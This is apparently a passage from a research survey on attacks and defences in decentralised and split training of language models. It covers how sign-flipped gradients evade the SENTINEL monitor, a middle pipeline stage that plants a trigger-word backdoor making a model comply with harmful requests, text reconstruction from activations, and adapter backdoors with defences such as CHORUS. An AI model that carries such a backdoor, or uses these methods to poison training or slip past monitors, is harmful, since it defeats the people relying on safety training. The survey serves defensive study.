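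### Flipped gradients

SENTINEL missed every worker that flipped the signs of its gradients. These attacks raised the loss from 3.82 in normal training to between 3.89 and 3.99, which corresponds to an increase in perplexity from about 46 to between 49 and 54. This is far from a collapse, but the project might never trace the loss of quality to an attack.

Gradient averages close to zero would explain why sign-flipped gradients go undetected. Raising a particular activation might reduce the loss on one text and increase it on the next, so the gradients at that position largely cancel out over time. If the average is 0 and the true gradient is 3, a worker can send −3 and the value will be just as far from the average. Activations often have a steadier average. If that average is 5 and the true activation is 6, flipping the sign moves it from 1 away from the average to 11 away.

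Averaging between workers also limits the harm. If eight workers would have sent the same weight gradient g and one sends −g instead, the average is (7g − g)/8 = 0.75g, which still points in the right direction. Averaging doesn't explain why flipping 1% of the signs did more harm than flipping all of them. Dolatabadi and colleagues found the same pattern on two other collections of text but don't discuss it.

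### What the convergence theorem covers

Dolatabadi and colleagues support these results by proving that if fewer than half of the workers at each stage are malicious, attackers who stay below a fixed threshold τ can't stop training from settling near a stationary point, where the gradient of the loss is zero. Training settles closer to such a point when the threshold is lower.

The proof first limits the size ε of the change that an undetected attacker can make to a tensor:

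ε ≤ τ / [L(1 + γ)],

where γ is the malicious share of the stage's workers, and L limits how much a distance can change when the tensors change. It then follows the error through the remaining stages to the weight gradients, and shows that training with momentum, which averages past gradients, tolerates errors of that size. Errors at early stages can matter more because they pass through more layers.

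The formula for ε gives a size below which a change to a tensor escapes detection, but SENTINEL can miss larger changes too. The constant L guarantees only that a small change to the tensor causes a small change in its distance from the average, so a large change may also leave that distance nearly the same. In the example above, replacing 3 with −3 changes the gradient by 6 but doesn't change its distance at all. The theorem covers only attackers who make small changes, so it doesn't account for every attack that SENTINEL misses.

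The sign flip ratio also violates one of the theorem's assumptions, because a tiny change to a value near zero can reverse its sign. The experiments used a different optimiser (AdamW) than the theorem, and a threshold that changed during training. The evidence that undetected attacks do limited harm therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

### Attackers who coordinate or know the defence

In a harder test, three of the eight workers at each stage were malicious, and all began attacking at the same time, each with a randomly assigned attack. SENTINEL detected 92.3% of the malicious workers on C4, and the loss was 3.831. Dolatabadi and colleagues also varied the share of malicious workers that sent disguised noise at once. Detection worked well until that share passed 60%, after which SENTINEL wrongly flagged many more honest workers.

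The SENTINEL paper also tests an attacker who knows how the defence works. The attacker keeps its own moving average with the same β as SENTINEL, then sends an old version of this average, shifted towards a chosen target and with a little noise added. Without a defence, this raised the loss to about 7.78, whether the attacker altered activations or gradients. With SENTINEL, which caught every attacker, the loss was 3.835 for activations and 3.818 for gradients.

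Dolatabadi and colleagues attribute this to the honest majority, since the attacker's own average is only part of the verifier's. But the attack isn't a very demanding test, because it never calculates the four distances or tries to keep them in the normal range. An attacker who understood the defence could do that, or could just flip the signs of its gradients.

### Larger models and longer training

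The largest test used a 4-billion-parameter model, 22 stages and 176 workers. Three-eighths of the workers at each attacked stage were malicious and used a mixture of activation attacks. SENTINEL caught 68.6% of them, and 94.9% of the workers it banned were malicious. The loss was 3.714 (a perplexity of 41.0), compared with 3.668 (39.2) in normal training.

SENTINEL's results were more uneven on a 1.2-billion-parameter model. When attackers sent activations from 100 steps earlier, it caught all of them, but only 37.5% of the workers it banned were malicious. Banning every worker would have given the same percentage, since three in eight were malicious. SENTINEL also missed all the attackers who added noise to gradients, an attack it had stopped immediately in the smaller model. The loss rose from 3.723 to 3.805. Dolatabadi and colleagues had adjusted β and the other settings for each configuration,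 and they say this one needs more tuning. A project training a new model may not know in advance which settings will work.

Most results come from a single run. Repeating two of the activation attacks five times gave nearly identical losses. Two models also trained for 30,000 steps with half of each attacked stage malicious, although the attackers started one at a time. The Llama model stayed within 0.01 of the normal loss on all three text datasets. A smaller GPT-2-style model did worse on C4, with a loss of 3.747 instead of 3.650, or about 10% higher perplexity.

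Dolatabadi and colleagues also ran SENTINEL in SWARM, with 128 workers on separate rented machines and 32 trainers. Against a mixture of attacks on activations and gradients, it caught two-thirds of the attackers and banned no honest workers. Training continued normally for all 2,500 steps with SENTINEL but broke down without it.

### Who has to be trusted

In these experiments, honest workers ran the first layer and the last two layers. Dolatabadi and colleagues consider this essential, because a dishonest first stage could poison the text and a dishonest last stage could change the labels. The project must therefore supply some of the computing power itself, in addition to the verifiers, which see every signal. The verifiers are fairly cheap. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that, for a 4-billion-parameter model, renting a trainer costs about $0.15 an hour and renting a worker $1.21.

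The first 1,000 steps must also be free of tampering, or the verifier's baseline for normal signals will be wrong. A project could run these steps on its own machines before letting anyone else join. In Dolatabadi and colleagues' example, it starts with 40 machines, one for each layer, and then admits 280 public ones. When the checks started earlier, they wrongly flagged honest machines more often because the signals were still changing quickly.

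An honest majority at every stage is harder to arrange. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that if the project assigns workers at random, every stage has an honest majority with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the number of malicious workers is at most

dp/2 − p√[(d/2) ln(p/δ)],

where p is the number of stages and d the number of workers at each. With 100 workers at each of 13 stages and δ = 0.05, up to a third of the workers can be malicious. But the main experiments had only eight workers per stage, and with d = 8 the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing.

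If each of 13 stages has eight workers, and each worker has a 25% chance of being malicious, the probability that at least one stage has four or more malicious workers is 79%. If each worker's chance is 10%, the probability is still 6%. The experiments avoided this problem by fixing the number of attackers at each stage.

One person can also register many machines. Long and colleagues consider an attacker who repeatedly leaves and returns under a new name to collect weights from different stages. A worker banned by SENTINEL could presumably return the same way. The two systems would need some adjustment to work together, because Long and colleagues' random matrices change the activations that SENTINEL averages. A verifier that had the new matrix T could convert the average exactly, since the average of hT is the average of h multiplied by T. Otherwise, it would have to restart its average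 each time the matrix changed.

SENTINEL doesn't check the weight gradients that workers at the same stage average. Those gradients need a separate defence, such as Krum, which Dolatabadi and colleagues found can run alongside SENTINEL.

Occasional recomputation could help with flipped gradients. Dolatabadi and colleagues reject random checks because some attacks ruin a model within a few steps, but SENTINEL already stops most of those attacks. In their example, the project keeps one trusted worker at each stage, with the weights needed to repeat another worker's calculations. If it repeated 1% of them, it would catch a worker that cheated at every step after about 100 steps on average. Neither Dolatabadi and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues tested SENTINEL combined with recomputation.

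### Training that converges can still include a backdoor

The theorem and nearly all the experiments concern the average loss, which a backdoor may hardly change. Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the threats they leave open. If the attacker plants one in the weights of its own stage and then computes honestly, its signals may stay within SENTINEL's normal range. Recomputation could expose the change if the next stage had kept an untampered copy of the weights.

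## Backdoors in split and decentralised fine-tuning of language models (2024–2026)

A pipeline stage can plant a backdoor by changing its own layers, even if it sends their correct output at every step. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, April 2026) demonstrates this on a language model and describes the attack as the first backdoor attack on pipeline parallelism. The attacker controls one middle stage, so it receives neither the users' text nor the model's answers, but it still makes the finished model comply with harmful requests whenever the prompt includes a trigger word.

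### A weight difference prepared in advance

The attack takes advantage of the fact that the project starts from a public model. Before the shared training begins, the attacker trains its own copy of that model to answer harmful requests if they include the trigger word and to refuse them otherwise. It trains only the layers of the stage it will run and keeps all the others fixed. If S is the stage's public weights and S′ its weights after this training, the attacker ends up with the difference

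Δ = S′ − S.

During the shared training, the attacker runs its stage normally but occasionally adds a small fraction of the difference Δ to the stage's weights, until it has added all of Δ. Researchers call such a difference a task vector, and had already used task vectors to combine the skills of separately fine-tuned models. Ersoy and colleagues chose this method because averaging the weights of two models can badly damage performance on the task the model is being trained for.

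The attack therefore alters weights and does not tamper with tensors. The change reaches the other stages only through the activations they receive, which they train on as usual.

### What the trigger does

Ersoy and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, which its developers had already trained to refuse harmful requests, on conversations about finance. They divided the model into four stages of four layers each and gave the attacker the second stage. After fine-tuning, they tested the model on harmful requests it had not seen in training and used another model, Llama Guard 3, to classify each answer as safe or unsafe.

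Without an attack, 80% of the answers were safe. Ersoy and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning itself caused some of the unsafe ones. With the attack and the trigger word, only 6% were safe, an attack success rate of 94%. The loss on finance conversations hardly changed. Gensyn, where two of the researchers work, adds in its post *Backdoor in the Middle* that the attacked model behaved much like the clean one when the trigger was absent. A project that monitored the loss and tested the model with harmful requests that lacked the trigger word would probably have found nothing wrong.

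Ersoy and colleagues then gave the finished model further safety training on harmful requests paired with good answers. The backdoor still worked on more than 60% of harmful requests. In a separate run, the attacker added all of Δ at the start, which caused a large spike in the loss. The safety training erased the backdoor in that run.

The paper doesn't explain why the gradual version lasts longer. One possible reason is that the last additions come later in training, so less fine-tuning follows that could weaken them. A sudden change might also push the other layers to compensate. "Erased" could be too strong a word, because Ersoy and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor could return. In Sanderson and colleagues' data-poisoning experiments, clean preference training seemed to remove a backdoor, but a little more poisoned data brought it back.

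### How far the result extends

Ersoy and colleagues tested the attack on only one billion-parameter model, with one trigger word, one attacked stage and one fine-tuning dataset. According to the abstract, the attack works whatever the model is learning. The attacker does prepare Δ without finance data, but the experiments cover only finance. Ersoy and colleagues say the attack would also work with reinforcement learning, which they didn't try, and they leave adapter training to future work.

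The attacker must know the public model and which of its layers they will run. Knowing the model is easy, since a project that distributes it among strangers can hardly keep its starting weights secret. An attacker who doesn't know their stage could prepare a separate difference for each possible one, though this would take more work.

Each stage in the experiment had only one worker. Averaging between several workers, as in larger projects, would make the attack harder.

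### Would the pipeline defences notice?

Ersoy and colleagues tested no defence, so what follows is inference. Recomputation, in which each stage repeats the previous stage's work on a copy of its layers, should expose the attack. The copy learns from the same gradients as the original but never receives any part of Δ, so the difference between their outputs grows with each addition. The next stage may have to tolerate small rounding differences, but if it tolerates a difference of 1% and each addition changes the output by 0.4%, the third addition exceeds the limit. The check would fail if the next stage took fresh weights from the attacker, because its copy would then contain the backdoor too.

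SENTINEL, which compares tensors with a moving average of earlier ones, would probably miss the attack. If the trigger word doesn't occur in the training text, the stage's response to it never appears in the traffic. SENTINEL could then detect only the effect of Δ on ordinary text. The almost unchanged loss suggests that this effect is small, and the moving average would gradually adjust to it. With a single worker per stage, the average would also consist entirely of the attacker's activations.

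With eight workers per stage, as in most of Dolatabadi and colleagues' experiments, the attacker would need to get Δ into the shared weights by sending false weight gradients. Because these are averaged across the eight workers, it would have to make the false part eight times as large, which a defence such as Krum might detect. SENTINEL relies on such defences to catch dishonest averaging. If the false gradients were accepted, all eight workers would have the backdoor, and differences between their activations would no longer identify the attacker.

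Gensyn warns in its post that verification systems based on learned patterns may provide no security against attacks like this one. This warning is consistent with the reasoning about SENTINEL, but it would not apply to verification by recomputation.

### Attacks that researchers have tried on language models

Ersoy and colleagues designed their attack for a language model, but most attacks on split learning were designed for image classifiers. In their April 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues list many of these image-classifier attacks as threats to the split fine-tuning of language models, including feature-space hijacking, flipped labels, perturbed activations, and backdoors planted by clients or the server. The survey marks the methods that were designed for language models or tested on one. All the marked attacks try to recover private text or labels, and none of the hijacking, poisoning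 or backdoor attacks is marked. The survey describes the core ideas of the unmarked attacks as "theoretically transferable".

*VFLAIR-LLM* (Gu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), the main benchmark for attacks and defences on split language models, also does not measure what happens when a party alters a tensor or when the client is malicious. It supports 16 types of model, 18 datasets, and both the two-part and the U-shaped split. Three of its five attacks reconstruct the client's text from activations, and the other two infer labels from gradients. Its nine defences are meant to stop these leaks. The attacker is always the party that holds most of the model, and it knows all the weights but follows the protocol.

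As of early October 2026, no one seems to have published a test of tensor tampering or a backdoor in a language model split between a client and a server. The table lists the closest experiments.

| Attack on image models | Closest test on a language model | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking the client's layers with false gradients | Politis and Pappas recovered text just by observing the traffic | Whether hijacking would reveal more |
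| Flipping labels | Sanderson and colleagues replaced whole answers in ordinary fine-tuning | Whether splitting the model changes the damage |
| Altering activations to lower accuracy | Lu and colleagues, and Dolatabadi and colleagues, in pipelines | The effect with one server and several clients |
| A client's activation trigger | None | Whether it works on text at all |
| A server's false activations or gradients that plant a backdoor | None | Whether it works on text at all |
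| A server's altered weights | Ersoy and colleagues, on one pipeline stage | Larger models, adapters and other triggers |

Text classification would be the easiest place to start adapting the image attacks. For ten of the datasets in Gu and colleagues' benchmark, the output is a single category or score, such as whether a film review is positive, so the attacks would need few changes.

### Public weights as a copy of the client

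The server attacks on image models depended on imitating the client's layers, and IBAS and Chronic Poisoning each used part of the training to build the imitation. With a public language model, the server has a good imitation of those layers before training starts.

*Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks for Large Language Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes a "not-too-far" property, meaning that fine-tuning doesn't drastically change what a language model learned in its original training. For an input x, the output of the client's fine-tuned layers, f_c(x), stays similar enough to the output of the public version of those layers, f_c⁰(x), that an attacker can work with f_c⁰ instead. Liu and colleagues describe this property as fine-tuned weights staying close to the public ones. Chen and colleagues define it in terms of activations, which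 matter more to an attacker because weights can change in ways that barely affect a layer's output.

They studied a server that follows the protocol but wants to read the client's text. The system was a U-shaped split of LLaMA2-chat-7B, which has 32 blocks of layers. The client normally held the first six and the last five. The attack has two parts:

1. The server runs other text through the public version of the first six blocks. It trains a small network to turn the resulting activations back into text, then applies this network to the client's real activations.
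2. It improves the result by searching for the text that best explains the activations and gradients it received from the client.

To test the property, Chen and colleagues let the client fine-tune its own layers on programming exercises before split training began. They also attacked Vicuna, which other developers had fine-tuned from LLaMA2, using only LLaMA2's public weights. The table gives ROUGE-L scores, which measure the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. A perfect reconstruction scores 100.

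| Client's earlier training | Norm of the client's adapters | Score after part 1 | Score after both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 80.5 | 93.2 |
| 4,800 steps | 26.3 | 78.0 | 91.7 |
| 14,400 steps | 29.9 | 81.1 | 92.1 |
| 24,000 steps | 32.9 | 82.6 | 95.1 |
| Vicuna | Not given | 82.3 | 96.5 |

The scores didn't fall as the client's weights moved further from the public ones. The norm is a rough measure of that distance because one of the two matrices in an adapter normally starts with random values, so the norm is well above zero before any training. The accuracy of an older attack that used only the gradients did fall, from 75.4 to 70.0.

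Fine-tuning seems to weaken reconstruction attacks more on image models than on language models. Chen and colleagues trained a similar network to reconstruct pictures from the sixth layer of ViT-large, a public image model. Its reconstructions got much worse as the client fine-tuned the model to classify dogs. Two epochs of fine-tuning hardly affected the same kind of attack on RoBERTa-large, a language model of similar size.

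This comparison covers only one model of each kind, and recovering text is less sensitive to error than recovering images. To recover a word, the attacker only has to choose the right token from a list, so a slightly shifted activation can still give the correct answer, whereas every small shift adds to the error in a recovered image. Chen and colleagues call their conclusion about image models preliminary.

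Their attacker only reads data, but it is reasonable to infer that the property also applies to backdoors. A backdoor needs a less accurate surrogate than a reconstruction does, because the server only has to know roughly how the client's layers respond to the trigger. In Pu and colleagues' attack on image classifiers, even a rather inaccurate surrogate was good enough. Ersoy and colleagues' result also suggests this, since they prepared Δ with the other stages fixed at their public weights, and it still worked after those stages had trained on finance data.

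The property helps a dishonest server more than a dishonest client. Chen and colleagues describe companies that keep most of a model secret and give clients only the first and last layers. Such a company knows the starting weights of the whole model, while a client knows only those of its own layers. The advantage disappears if the parties train a model from random weights, as in Dolatabadi and colleagues' main experiments.

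### Answers instead of classes

An image backdoor has one target, such as the label "aeroplane". A language model produces a sequence, and the attacker may want a kind of behaviour rather than a particular sentence. Ersoy and colleagues' backdoor had to produce a different harmful answer to each request, so the attacker needed many example answers, and the researchers needed a second model to judge whether the attack had succeeded. A backdoor that always produces the same refusal is more like an image backdoor.

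The loss for a text of T tokens is an average over the positions,

L = −(1/(T − 1)) Σ log p(x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ | x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᵗ⁾), summed from t = 1 to T − 1.

In IBAS, the server replaces a few of the client's activations and gives each of them the target label. To do the same with text, a server in a two-part split would have to replace the activations for a whole passage and supply a next token at every position in the answer, which amounts to inserting a complete training example. But a server that trains its own layers may not need false activations, because it can run poisoned text through the public first layers and train on the result between the client's steps, without altering any message.

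A client that fine-tunes a language model on its own text can also plant a backdoor by writing the trigger and the bad answer into its data. This is easier than VILLAIN and similar attacks, which have to infer the labels, because the client's labels are the next tokens in its own text. Activation triggers would still matter where several parties hold different information about the same customer and one of them contributes text.

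An activation trigger could have a wider effect in a language model than in a classifier. Models such as GPT-2 and Llama process text from left to right, so altering the activation of one token can change the predictions at that position and all later ones. If the server still runs its part of a split model during text generation, every new token passes through it, so it could interfere with each one and may not need a backdoor.

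### Frozen weights and adapters

Ersoy and colleagues changed all the weights in their stage, but most fine-tuning of large models changes only adapters. In some systems, the server trains nothing.

Low rank doesn't prevent a backdoor in itself. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that poisoned training data can reliably plant one in an adapter. What the adapter's form makes harder is adding a prepared difference halfway through training. Suppose the stage's current adapter is AB and the attacker's difference is A′B′, both of rank r. Their sum can have rank 2r, which is too high for an adapter of rank r. Adding the matrices separately doesn't give the right result either:

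(A + A′)(B + B′) = AB + A′B′ + AB′ + A′B.

The last two terms are unwanted, and they change as A and B train. The attacker could approximate the sum it wants with the closest rank-r adapter, but nobody seems to have tested whether the backdoor would survive the approximation.

A dishonest server could instead alter the frozen weights. The basic protocol doesn't prevent this, and the client can't see those weights during training. The change lasts only while people use the server's copy of the model, so it disappears if the client later combines its adapters with a fresh download of the public model. However, the adapters were trained with the altered weights and could have picked up some of the resulting behaviour.

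Frozen weights are also much easier to check than trained ones. Anyone who receives the finished model can compare the frozen part with the public release, value by value, and any difference proves tampering or error. Trained weights can't be checked this way because every value is supposed to have changed. The comparison requires the server to hand over the weights it used, so it doesn't help a client that only rents the model.

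### The U-shaped split

Pu and colleagues attacked the U-shaped split by using clusters of the server's outputs in place of the missing labels. This method would be difficult to apply to next-token prediction, which would need a cluster for every token in the vocabulary.

If the language model is public, the server can put the public first and last layers around its own and train the whole model on poisoned text with the correct loss, without needing the clusters. Chen and colleagues' attack already uses the public last layers similarly, to work out which tokens would have produced the gradients the client returned.

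The server in a U-shaped split is in almost the same position as Ersoy and colleagues' attacker. It holds layers in the middle of the model and receives activations from one side and gradients from the other, but never the text or the answers. It also tends to hold more of the model. In Chen and colleagues' usual setup, the server ran 21 of 32 blocks, whereas Ersoy and colleagues' attacker held a quarter of the layers. The same attack should therefore be at least as feasible for the server, provided it trains its layers. A client could catch the attack by recomputation only if it could store and run a copy of the server's layers, in which case it would have little reason to split the model.

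Keeping text and answers away from the middle of the pipeline may give little protection. Chen and colleagues' inversion network scored above 90 when reconstructing text from the early layers of large models such as LLaMA2, although deeper cuts generally made reconstruction harder. An attacker in the second stage of a pipeline could perhaps read much of the training text and adapt its backdoor to the subject. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes a related attack on federated learning by a server with no data of its own. The server reconstructs some of the clients' text from their gradients, uses two other language models to turn this text into a poisoned dataset, and plants a backdoor in a question-answering model with almost no loss of quality.

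### When participants exchange adapters

Most recent work on backdoors in collaborative fine-tuning concerns systems in which every participant holds the complete model and shares only its adapter. These experiments show how much easier it is to test a model when you have all of it, but not how tampering with activations would work.

Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied 16 participants who average their adapters with their neighbours' and have no central server. One attacker trained its own adapter to make the model refuse any request that contained a trigger word. The honest participants never trained on a poisoned example, but the backdoor spread to them through the averages, and they passed it on. The backdoor had almost no effect for the first twelve rounds, but by the last round it worked 78% of the time on the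 worst-affected honest participant.

Their defence, CHORUS, has each participant question the adapters it receives. It uses two tests:

1. The participant shows the model an example in which a request with an arbitrary odd word gets a refusal, then makes a new request with the same word. A backdoored model copies the refusal much more often than a clean one, even if the word isn't the attacker's trigger.
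2. The participant collects refusal sentences that the model may have memorised. It then measures how much more likely each one becomes when the prompt includes it as an example. A sentence that the model has already memorised hardly becomes more likely.

The participants who received the same adapter vote on the first test and share the sentences they found for the second. In the main experiment, the tests missed 10% and 8% of the attacker's adapters when used alone, but none when used together. Across two models and two datasets, the attack's average success rate among the attacker's neighbours fell from 48–63% to at most 2.2%. CHORUS wrongly rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters. It assumes that most of each participant's neighbours are honest.

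A server can also compare complete updates. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that malicious clients in federated fine-tuning of 7-billion-parameter models resembled one another more than honest clients did, because they all trained towards the same backdoor. Their defence groups clients by how similar their adapters are and ignores those outside the majority group. It identified clients correctly 95.5% of the time on average, although some backdoors still succeeded in 15% to 21% of cases.

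A pipeline stage can't be checked by its neighbour with either method. Four layers from the middle of a model can't respond to prompts on their own, and with one worker per stage there is no second set of weights to compare. A project could assemble the whole model at intervals and test it with prompts, if the participants were willing to hand over their weights. CHORUS would need new tests for this, because its current ones detect a model that refuses too readily, while Ersoy and colleagues' backdoor makes the model comply.
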